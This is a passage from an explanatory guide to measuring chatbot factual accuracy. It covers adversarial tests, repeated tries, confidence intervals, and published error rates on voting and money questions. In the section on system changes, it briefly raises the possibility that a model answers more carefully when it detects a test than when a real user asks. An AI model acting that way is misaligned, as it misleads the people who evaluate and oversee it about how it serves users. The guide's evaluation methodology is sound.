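The six agents fabricated between 10% and 15% of the claims that Zhan and colleagues checked. The 100 requests behind those figures were chosen to cause trouble, and Zhan and colleagues rightly call the set a stress test. The results on the 50 requests with short answers are even less representative of normal use. Half of these requests were answerable and half were impossible, and an agent got credit if either of two attempts was correct. Salesforce's agent had the highest accuracy, 40%, but it got all its points by rejecting 20 of the 25 impossible requests and answered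 none of the answerable ones correctly. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on each kind. These results don't show that Salesforce's agent is the best of the six, or that it never answers a question correctly.

#### Why use such questions at all

Ordinary questions are a slow way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one question in 1,000, a test with 40 randomly chosen questions has a 4% chance of including one that reveals it. The tester would need about 3,000 random questions for a 95% chance. A tester who already suspects that the assistant accepts false premises about renewals can find out with a handful of questions containing such premises.

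Rare faults can matter a great deal. An assistant that answers thousands of people a month will get a one-in-1,000 question several times, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* arose from a single conversation. Adversarial questions also help staff find the cause of an error. If the assistant gives the right loan period until a borrower objects, staff know to work on how it handles disagreement rather than on the documents.

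Failed questions are worth keeping for the same reason. Each new version of the assistant should have to pass them, once someone has rechecked their reference answers, which are wrong more often than those for other questions. The assistant may pass those exact questions and still have the underlying fault, for instance if staff add the renewal limit to its instructions. A few new questions of the same kind, perhaps about unlimited reservations, would show whether the fix extends beyond the original questions.

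The library should be careful when it uses its assistant's past failures to choose a replacement. Suppose it has saved 30 questions that its current assistant got wrong, and a rival product answers 15 of them correctly. The rival may be no more accurate overall, since model B also scored 50% on the questions that model A failed, and the two were equally accurate. To compare the products fairly, the staff could write 30 new questions using the same methods, put them all to both assistants and keep every result, including those for questions that both answer correctly.

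## Repeated questions, rewordings and the number of test items

Most tests put each question to a model once. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the library's assistant may tell one borrower that a DVD loan lasts seven days and another that it lasts fourteen. A tester who repeats the question *k* times can calculate three different figures. If *p* is the chance that any one answer is right, and the tries are independent, they are:

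| Quantity | Formula | *p* = 99%, ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | *p* | 99% |
| At least one of *k* answers is right | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | Almost 100% |
| All *k* answers are right | *p*ᵏ | 90.4% |

A borrower usually asks once, so the first figure is the best guide to how many borrowers get a right answer. The second is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among several, such as a programmer who can run each version of a program. A borrower who sees both "seven days" and "fourteen days" can't tell which to believe. Staff can use the third to judge how far they can depend on the answer to a question that hundreds of people will ask.

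The 90.4% figure is usually too low, because tries are seldom independent. Suppose the assistant always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right half the time. Its accuracy on a single try is 99%, and on average it answers just over 98% of the questions correctly all ten times. If it instead had a 99% chance of answering each question correctly, it would answer about 10 of the 100 wrongly at least once in ten tries. The first case is much easier to fix, since staff have only two questions to look into.

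Repeated tries can also all fail for the same reason. If the search step keeps fetching the version of the page from before 1 March, ten tries in one afternoon may all give the wrong answer, "fourteen days".

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of whether models get easy tasks right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or colours but need the same skill. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. The 18 models tested had no search or other tools, and each answered every prompt six times.

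The main score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times. The model answers each prompt six times, and the prompt's score is the fraction of the 15 possible sets of four answers that contain no wrong answer. A prompt with six right answers scores 1, one with five scores 1/3, one with four scores 1/15, and one with fewer scores 0. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so a single wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

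| Model | One try | All four tries at one prompt | At least one of a family's 16 tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score for answering a prompt correctly on all 16 tries. If every try on every prompt had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, it would have got all 16 right on only about 70% of prompts. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts.

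Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That standard is generous, because a model can meet it while always failing three of the four prompts in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on single prompts suggest otherwise. It got 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all its errors came from about 2% of prompts that it almost never got right. Inconsistency was a bigger problem for weaker models. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

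The family score is easy to misread as accuracy on individual questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. That figure is the gap between 100 percent and the model's score for whole families over 16 tries. On a single try at a single prompt, the model was wrong about one time in 45.

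The writers kept only prompts that at least one model on an earlier panel had failed, so error rates on ordinary easy tasks should be lower. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly.

The test has only limited relevance to factual questions. More than half of its prompts include an image, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving one, for example by miscounting objects. The library's assistant doesn't handle images. The more relevant errors are the 8% in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. The scoring method would suit the library's assistant well. A family of questions might cover the loan periods of books, DVDs and two other kinds of item, and the assistant would pass only if it got all four right every time.

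### Rewording a question

Real borrowers also phrase the same question differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took questions from four existing tests, had GPT-4.1 mini reword them, and used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. They set the 13 models they tested to answer without random word choice, so that differences between answers would come from the wording. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models they tested, although it is now old:

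| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% |
| Average over all wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% |
| Right in at least one wording | 49.2% | 85.7% |
| Right in every wording | 25.0% | 58.5% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, because rewording turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. One wording per question is therefore enough to estimate average accuracy fairly, but it is weak evidence of whether any particular answer is reliable. Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording, it got about a third wrong in at least one other wording.

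Some of those failures may be faults in the test. People who checked about 1,250 of the rewordings agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning, depending on the set, so a few probably changed the question. The share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording also falls as a tester adds wordings, so tests with different numbers of wordings aren't comparable on this measure.

Faghih and colleagues had models reword each question before answering it. They count this as an improvement because six of seven models gave more right answers, but for some models the gain was too small to justify the increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far less often.

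The library could ask about DVDs in three ways: "How long can I keep a DVD?", "What's the loan period for films on DVD?" and "dvd how many days". It should leave out "When is my DVD due back?", which sounds similar, but the answer depends on when the borrower took the DVD out.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Answers can also change over weeks. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote its own reference answers and graded replies on five criteria:

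- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the reply cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether replies on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

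Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

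In the first five months of an earlier trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in chatbots' replies about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave a correct answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. Publishing a correction can improve later results on the same claim without making the chatbot better at checking new ones, a problem that TruthfulQA shares.

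An answer can change between Sunday and Monday because of random word choice, new search results, a product update, or a change in the facts. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes asking the same questions every day, which is a good way to detect such changes but does little to explain them. The library could ask each question five times on each day. If the answers vary as much within each day as between the two days, random word choice is the most likely explanation.

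Twenty-two questions can establish that a kind of error happens, since one clear case is enough for that, but they are far too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong about public affairs in general. Asking the same questions every day for ten weeks adds no new questions, but the 1,540 answers it produces from each chatbot show a lot about how stable that chatbot's answers to them are.

### Confidence intervals

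Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Another sample would give a somewhat different score, and a confidence interval expresses how different. If many samples were drawn and a 95% confidence interval calculated from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for the whole pool.

For an observed error rate *q* on *n* independent questions, the usual calculation is

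standard error = √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

95% interval = *q* ± 1.96 × standard error

The library's assistant got 2 of 40 questions wrong, so *q* is 5% and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes negative error rates, though these are impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this calculation is unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the calculation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model makes no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

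One of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate:

95% interval = (*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 2 errors in 40 questions, this gives an error rate between 1.4% and 16.5%. An assistant that scores 95% on the test could therefore be from about 83% to 99% accurate on questions of this kind. With 20 errors in 400 questions, the error rate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to between 3.3% and 7.6%.

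The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the test includes, not for grading mistakes or for differences between the test questions and those that borrowers ask.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose that the assistant gets all 40 questions right. Its true error rate is probably not zero, and a simple rule gives an upper limit. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms,

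*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Questions, all answered correctly | 3/*n* | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An assistant that gets one question in 14 wrong could thus still get a perfect score on 40 questions. The library needs 300 questions and no errors to claim an error rate below about 1%. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would take about 475 questions. The top row would apply to a chatbot that got all of Full Fact's questions right only if Full Fact had drawn them at random from a larger set, but it chose them for their subjects.

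Kelly and colleagues report 136 out of 136 families as 100%, with a 95% interval from 97.3% to 100%. That interval allows a failure rate of up to 2.7%, compared with a limit of 2.2% from the rule of three. Their limit is higher because they use a Wilson interval, which splits the 5% error probability between its two ends, while the rule puts it all at one end.

The rule also applies only if the questions are new to the assistant. If it gets 3 of 300 wrong, and staff fix those three answers and rerun the test, they can't use the new perfect score to establish a 1% limit on the error rate and would need 300 new questions to do so.

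### Several questions from one document

The staff might reach 300 questions by writing five about each of 60 documents. Questions about the same document aren't independent. If the search step can't find the document about fees, the assistant will probably get all five questions about it wrong. Statisticians call each group of related questions a cluster.

In a test with equal clusters of *m* questions, where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster,

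effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0, the library has as much evidence as 300 independent questions would give. If *ρ* is 0.3, it has as much as about 136 would give, and if each document's questions always pass or fail together, it has as much as 60 would give.

The loss of precision can vary widely between tests, so a tester has to calculate it for each one. Miller examined Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the clusters of questions about the same passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by just 10%.

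This calculation doesn't work when there are no errors, because the data then contain no information about whether errors come in groups. It is safer to count documents than questions. If the assistant answers every question about 60 randomly chosen documents correctly, the upper limit is 3/60, or 5%. If the staff counted questions instead, they would get 1%, which could be much too low.

Rewordings and repeated tries form clusters too. Forty questions in three wordings, with five tries each, produce 600 answers about only 40 facts. The simplest solution is to average the 15 answers to each question and calculate the interval from the 40 averages. *Humanity's First Exam* instead calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with whole questions, and cites a 2026 finding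 by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

Repeated tries still help, because they reduce the uncertainty that comes from random word choice. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two tries per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of tries can reduce it by more than two thirds, since the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against turning down the randomness setting instead, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the result less precise. The library should test with the setting that its borrowers get.

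### Comparing two assistants

When two assistants answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Suppose that the library's current assistant gets 380 of 400 right and a rival gets 368, a difference of 3 percentage points:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current assistant right | 362 | 18 |
| Current assistant wrong | 6 | 14 |

If the tester ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the rival might be as good or better. But the assistants had the same result on 376 questions, and those say nothing about which is more accurate. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only one assistant got right, here 18 and 6, the standard error of the difference is

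√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

This comes to 1.2 points, and the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 5.4 points. The current assistant is probably better, though perhaps not by much. Pairing made the difference clear without adding questions, because the two assistants got many of the same questions wrong.

When two systems' results differ on only a few questions, an exact calculation is safer. In the earlier example, the library's assistant got 38 out of 40 and a rival got 25. Suppose the assistant alone answered 14 questions correctly and the rival alone answered one. If the two were equally good, each of these 15 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1 would happen about once in 1,000 times, so this is strong evidence that the assistant is better. If a new version of the assistant scores 38 and the old one 36, the split might be 3 to 1. Equally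 good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time, so the staff would have no real evidence of an improvement.

They can also work out beforehand how many questions they need. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions, assuming the two models' results are moderately correlated. The results of the library's two assistants are more strongly correlated, so the same formula gives about 515. If the questions come in groups, more are needed.

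A small gap between two assistants' scores may also come from randomness in how they choose words. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running both assistants several times and averaging the results for each question makes this randomness less likely to mislead.

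Comparing more than two assistants also raises the risk of finding a false difference. Six assistants make 15 pairs, and if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false difference for each pair, the chance of at least one is well above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 15 and require evidence at the 0.33% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and argues that claims about rank need both the pairing and such a correction. The 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* make 153 pairs. GPT-6.2 Sol is second with 86.9% and Gemini 4 Neon third with 85.8%, but each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

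## Why a test suite may not represent what users ask

Suppose the library's assistant gets 95% on a test with 400 questions, correct references and a careful grader. That is a fairly precise result for questions like those in the test. The staff might go further and conclude that borrowers get right answers 95% of the time, but this follows only if six other things are true:

1. Each kind of question makes up about the same share of the test as of real use.
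2. The test covers every topic that borrowers ask about.
3. The assistant hasn't already seen the test questions with their answers.
4. The system that the staff tested is the one on the website.
5. The assistant answers a tester in the same way as it answers a borrower.
6. Neither the system nor the borrowers' questions change after the test.

They rarely all hold, but some failures do much more damage than others.

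### The question mix

Say the staff write a new test with 100 questions of each of three kinds. The assistant makes few mistakes on the simple questions and many on those with false premises:

| Kind of question | Error rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan periods and opening hours | 2% | One third | 80% |
| Fees and reservations | 5% | One third | 15% |
| False premises | 30% | One third | 5% |

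On the test, the average error rate is (2 + 5 + 30) / 3, or 12.3%. For borrowers, it is 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 30, or about 3.9%. The test's error rate is therefore about three times the rate borrowers encounter, even if every answer is graded correctly.

A mismatch can also hide errors. If borrowers could find answers to most simple questions on an FAQ page, the questions they still asked the assistant might be 20% simple, 20% about fees and reservations, and 60% based on a false premise. The error rate would then be 19.4%.

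Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of real use is called reweighting. It lets the staff keep equal groups, which help them find faults in rare kinds of question, and still estimate how often borrowers get wrong answers. But they have to know the shares. They could estimate these by sorting a fortnight's emails and front-desk enquiries into the three groups, though people may ask a website different things from what they ask a librarian. The questions within each group also have to resemble real ones. If borrowers' questions about loan periods are harder than the staff's, the 2% is too low and reweighting won't correct it. In this example, simple questions make up most of real use, and their error rate is based on only 2 mistakes in 100 questions, so chance alone could move the 3.9% considerably.

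### Topics that the test leaves out

Suppose that a tenth of borrowers' questions fall outside all three groups, because nobody thought to test questions about printing, study rooms or the local history archive. The other nine tenths contribute 0.9 × 3.85, or about 3.5, percentage points to the overall error rate. That rate could then be anywhere from about 3.5%, if the assistant gets every question on the missing topics right, to about 13.5%, if it gets them all wrong.

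Reweighting can't narrow that range, because it multiplies measured error rates and the test has none for printing. Writing more questions about DVDs doesn't help either.

Both ends of the range are unlikely, so one could reasonably assume that the missing topics are as hard as the worst measured group. At a 30% error rate, they would add 3 percentage points, for a total of about 6.5%. This estimate may be too low, because the staff may have left a topic out of the test for the same reason they left it out of the documents, in which case the assistant has no documents to answer from. It is better to collect real questions on the missing topics and test the assistant on them. If it got 10 of 50 wrong, the overall estimate would be about 5.5%.

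Public tests leave out most of what any one organisation needs to test. In *SimpleQA Verified*, 18% of the questions are about politics, 12% about sports and 10% about music. Reweighting the questions could not produce an estimate of a model's accuracy on a particular library's fees, because the test contains no questions about them.

### Published error rates for voting questions

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations published error rates for chatbots' answers about voting. The rates ranged from 0% to 48%, mainly because the organisations asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

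States United, an American nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature routine election questions, such as how to register to vote, when the primary is and who is running for governor. Its report *AI and Elections* (2026) found verifiable factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's across six states in autumn 2025, but in none of 402 responses (0%) in January and February 2026.

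That improvement is hard to interpret because the second round covered only three of the six states, and partway through it Google began replacing many of its written answers with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which made no claims a grader could mark wrong. ChatGPT also left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and States United counted those answers as incomplete rather than inaccurate.

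A harder set of questions produced more errors a few months later. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 with 15 voter questions for each of ten states. They chose the states partly because the rules there had changed recently or were in dispute, and 8 of the 15 questions were specific to the state. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear, for a total of 29% (the figures are rounded).

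Arizona was in both studies, so the choice of states doesn't fully explain the difference. One question in the later study was how voters can fix a ballot signature that officials can't verify. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an old deadline of five business days after the election, but the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. A model could answer all of States United's questions correctly and still get this one wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues also weighted every question equally, so the signature deadline affected the score as much as whether people can vote by mail, although far more voters probably ask about voting by mail. They rightly warn against treating their results as typical of the whole country.

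Popular searches are a better guide to what people ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study that took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered candidates, likely winners and voting rules. In an October sample, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, while 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. A report could lead with either figure. Autocomplete is still an imperfect guide because people may type different things into a search engine and a chatbot, and a list of popular searches doesn't show what share of users ask each question.

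*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a 48% "error rate", which is the share of cases in which chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address in a *Washington Post* test. When they did name a district, 22% of the answers were wrong. About 11% of all attempts therefore produced a wrong district, and about 41% produced the right one. Any of the failures that sent the voter to an official lookup tool would be good answers.

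A Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, May 2026). The study's questions came from a larger set about the news.

| Study | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Routine questions in three states | Verifiable factual errors | 0% |
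| Gardner | Popular searches about 63 close races | Clear factual errors | 5.1% |
| Gardner | Only those about how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate facts | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten higher-risk states | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | The same | Incomplete or unclear answers as well | 29% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Elections, within a set about the news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
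| *Washington Post*, in Wilkins | The district for an exact address | No district found | 48% |

The studies also tested different products, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the questions alone. None of the rates estimates how often voters in general get a false answer.

### Published error rates for personal finance

In September 2026 the British firm Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, reported that chatbots made mistakes in 57% of their answers about money. For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn asked each of 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, repeating each question five times.

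The mix of questions explains only part of that high failure rate, because the models often failed even the easiest ones. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that they failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% of the time on the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

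To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Omissions accounted for more than half of the failures (18.4% for missing figures, limits or deadlines, and 37.1% for other kinds of incompleteness). Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. "Wrong most of the time" is therefore a misleading summary if readers take it to mean that most answers contain something false.

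Omissions can still do serious harm. In an example from Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, models advised people in debt to pay off their highest-interest debts first. That is often good advice, but someone who follows it before paying their rent could be evicted. A strict standard makes sense for such questions, as long as the published figure comes with its definition.

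The consumer organisation Which? tested chatbots on 15 common money questions that it chose from search trends. Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* explains that experts gave each answer up to 20 marks on each of five criteria, including accuracy, for a total out of 100. An otherwise excellent answer that left out one deadline might lose a few marks from Which? but would fail Saturn's test. A score of 80 from Which? wouldn't mean that 80% of answers were right, so its results aren't comparable with Saturn's even where the questions overlap.

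### Differences in form

Test questions are usually short, complete and correctly spelled, and each one starts a new conversation. Real users' questions about the same facts often aren't like that.

**Context that users leave out.** A test made up of direct questions about a rule doesn't show whether a model will mention the rule to users who don't know to ask about it. In Utah, postal voters have to write a four-digit identification number on their ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by post, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

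**Long conversations.** In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave models one piece per message. Performance on six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, was on average 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. Models often made an assumption too early and then stuck to it. Those models are now old, and the tasks were more complicated than looking up a loan period. But a borrower might well ask "How long can I keep it?", add "It's a DVD" after the first reply, and mention only later that they have already renewed it twice. Pressure can also build up over a conversation, as Dutta and colleagues found with one small model.

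**Typing errors.** In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages with changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and emotional wording. The changes made models more likely to tell patients to manage their condition at home. The study tested medical advice rather than factual accuracy, and a misspelling probably matters less in a question like "how long can i keep a dvdd". It could matter more if it stops the search step from finding the right page.

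**Other languages.** De la Fuente and colleagues asked the same voting questions in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and all six models did worse, mostly because answers left out details, not because they made false statements. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish answers to voting questions were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

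The languages users write in can affect the overall score. If a fifth of users wrote in Spanish, the overall score would be about 68%, compared with 71% for English alone. That small difference would hide a large gap in how well the system serves the two groups, so a tester should also publish the score for each language.

The library's staff could take 50 of their existing test questions and add a version of each with typing errors, one spread over three messages and one in the second most common language among their borrowers. Each version has the same reference answer as the original, so a lower score would suggest that the form of the question caused the drop. Staff should also include some broad questions, such as "How does borrowing work?", and decide in advance which rules a good answer has to mention.

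### Leaked questions

If test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering them. A closed-book test is supposed to measure what a model has learned, but the tested facts no longer represent the rest of its knowledge, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may know those answers and little else.

Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the test by Haas and colleagues. Epoch AI has not confirmed it, but the suspicion is a reason for caution about the model's score on that test.

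Test makers can look for leaks by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private sets. A model that had memorised the public questions should do better on them than on private questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis compared the two sets of scores for 86 models when it released version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience*. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.991, and on average models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence against a large, widespread leak.

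Comparing public and private scores across 86 models gives weaker evidence about any single model than about the group. If leaked questions had added 17 points to one model's public score, the average would have risen by only 0.2 points. Individual models can also differ from the overall trend despite a high correlation. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave typical deviations of about 4 points. To check a particular model, it is therefore better to look at its own gap between public and private scores.

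The comparison also can't detect a leak that affects both sets equally. Testers have to send the private questions to each company's model, so they depend on the company not to train on them. Results on the two sets may also agree partly because Jackson and colleagues chose the original public questions to match the full set. The comparison will be more informative when Artificial Analysis repeats it with models trained after the questions came out.

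The library's questions are unlikely to be in a model's training data if the staff never publish them. Someone is more likely to save the spreadsheet of questions and reference answers by accident in the folder that the assistant searches. The assistant could then find every answer, and the test would measure little more than whether the search works. The test also becomes a poorer measure of accuracy if the staff keep adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes the same 400 questions. To prevent this, they could set aside 100 questions and use them only for the final test.

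### Changes to the system and its use

Testers often can't test exactly what the public uses. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through an API, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards in the companies' own apps. They tested Meta's model by hand through its chatbot, so they don't consider its results directly comparable with the others. The library can avoid this problem by asking its questions through the chat window on its own website. Even then, a model might answer more carefully when it detects a test than when a borrower asks.

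A correct result can also go out of date quickly. In States United's second round, 55.6% of Google's written answers mentioned a state's official election site before Google changed the format in February 2026. Afterwards, many responses contained only nine words and a list of links, and none of these recommended an official site. A study that ended in January would have described a product that many voters no longer saw a week later. The facts also changed. In early 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, and in June one model was still giving the old date.

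Borrowers' questions can change even if the assistant and the rules don't. Suppose that after a few months people begin to trust the assistant with more complicated matters, and the mix shifts from 80%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 25% and 15%. With the same error rates of 2%, 5% and 30%, the overall rate rises from 3.9% to 7.0%. The old test would give 12.3% before and after the shift, so rerunning it wouldn't show the increase. The staff would have to sort a new sample of real questions every few months and recalculate the weights.

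### Comparing versions with a narrow test

One could argue that narrow tests are still good enough for comparing a new version of a model with the old one, which is all most testers want to do.

There is some evidence that the ranking of models carries over from one set of voting questions to another. On English voting questions, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. ChatGPT also did better than Claude in Gardner's study, which used different questions and a different definition of an error. ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in ten, and Claude in one in three. It would be a mistake to extend this ranking to money questions. In Saturn's study, Claude Opus 5 was the best model and Claude Haiku 4.5 the worst, so a ranking by brand would mean very little.

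The reply can also fail when a new version improves on one kind of question and gets worse on another:

| Kind of question | Old version's error rate | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loan periods and opening hours | 2% | 4% |
| Fees and reservations | 5% | 5% |
| False premises | 30% | 15% |
| Average on the test, with equal groups | 12.3% | 8.0% |
| Average for borrowers, at 80%, 15% and 5% | 3.9% | 4.7% |

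The new version scores much better on the test but gives borrowers more wrong answers. The staff might have added an instruction to question every assumption, which helped the model catch false premises but also muddled some of its simple answers.

If the new version is at least as good on every group of questions, it is at least as good overall, however often borrowers ask each kind. If it is better on some groups and worse on others, the staff need to know how often borrowers ask each kind to tell which version is better overall. They should therefore compare the versions group by group before looking at the average.

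Topics missing from the test suite are still a risk, particularly after a change that could affect them differently from the topics it covers. Correcting one loan period in the documents is unlikely to affect answers about study rooms, but replacing the model, rewriting the instructions or changing the search step easily could. After a change of that kind, the staff should add questions about study rooms before they rely on the comparison.

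## Measuring accuracy on real conversations

Staff who don't know what borrowers will ask can look at their past questions. Developers call real users' conversations with a deployed system "production traffic". A company can use records of these conversations to test accuracy in three main ways. Outsiders can't see the records, but they can ask the product their own questions.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
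|---|---|---|
| Grade a random sample of conversations | How often current users get wrong answers | Very rare errors, or the accuracy of a version nobody has used yet |
| Collect conversations that users flagged as wrong | Whether a new version repeats known errors | How often users get wrong answers |
| Replay past conversations with a new version | How often the new version would be wrong if people went on asking the same things | The effect of a change in what people ask |
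| Audit the product from outside | How the product answers the auditors' questions | How it answers users' own questions |

### Grading a random sample

Suppose the library's assistant has 3,000 conversations a month. Staff check one answer from each of 100 randomly chosen conversations and find 4 wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Staff don't have to reweight this result, because each kind of question appears in the sample about as often as borrowers ask it.

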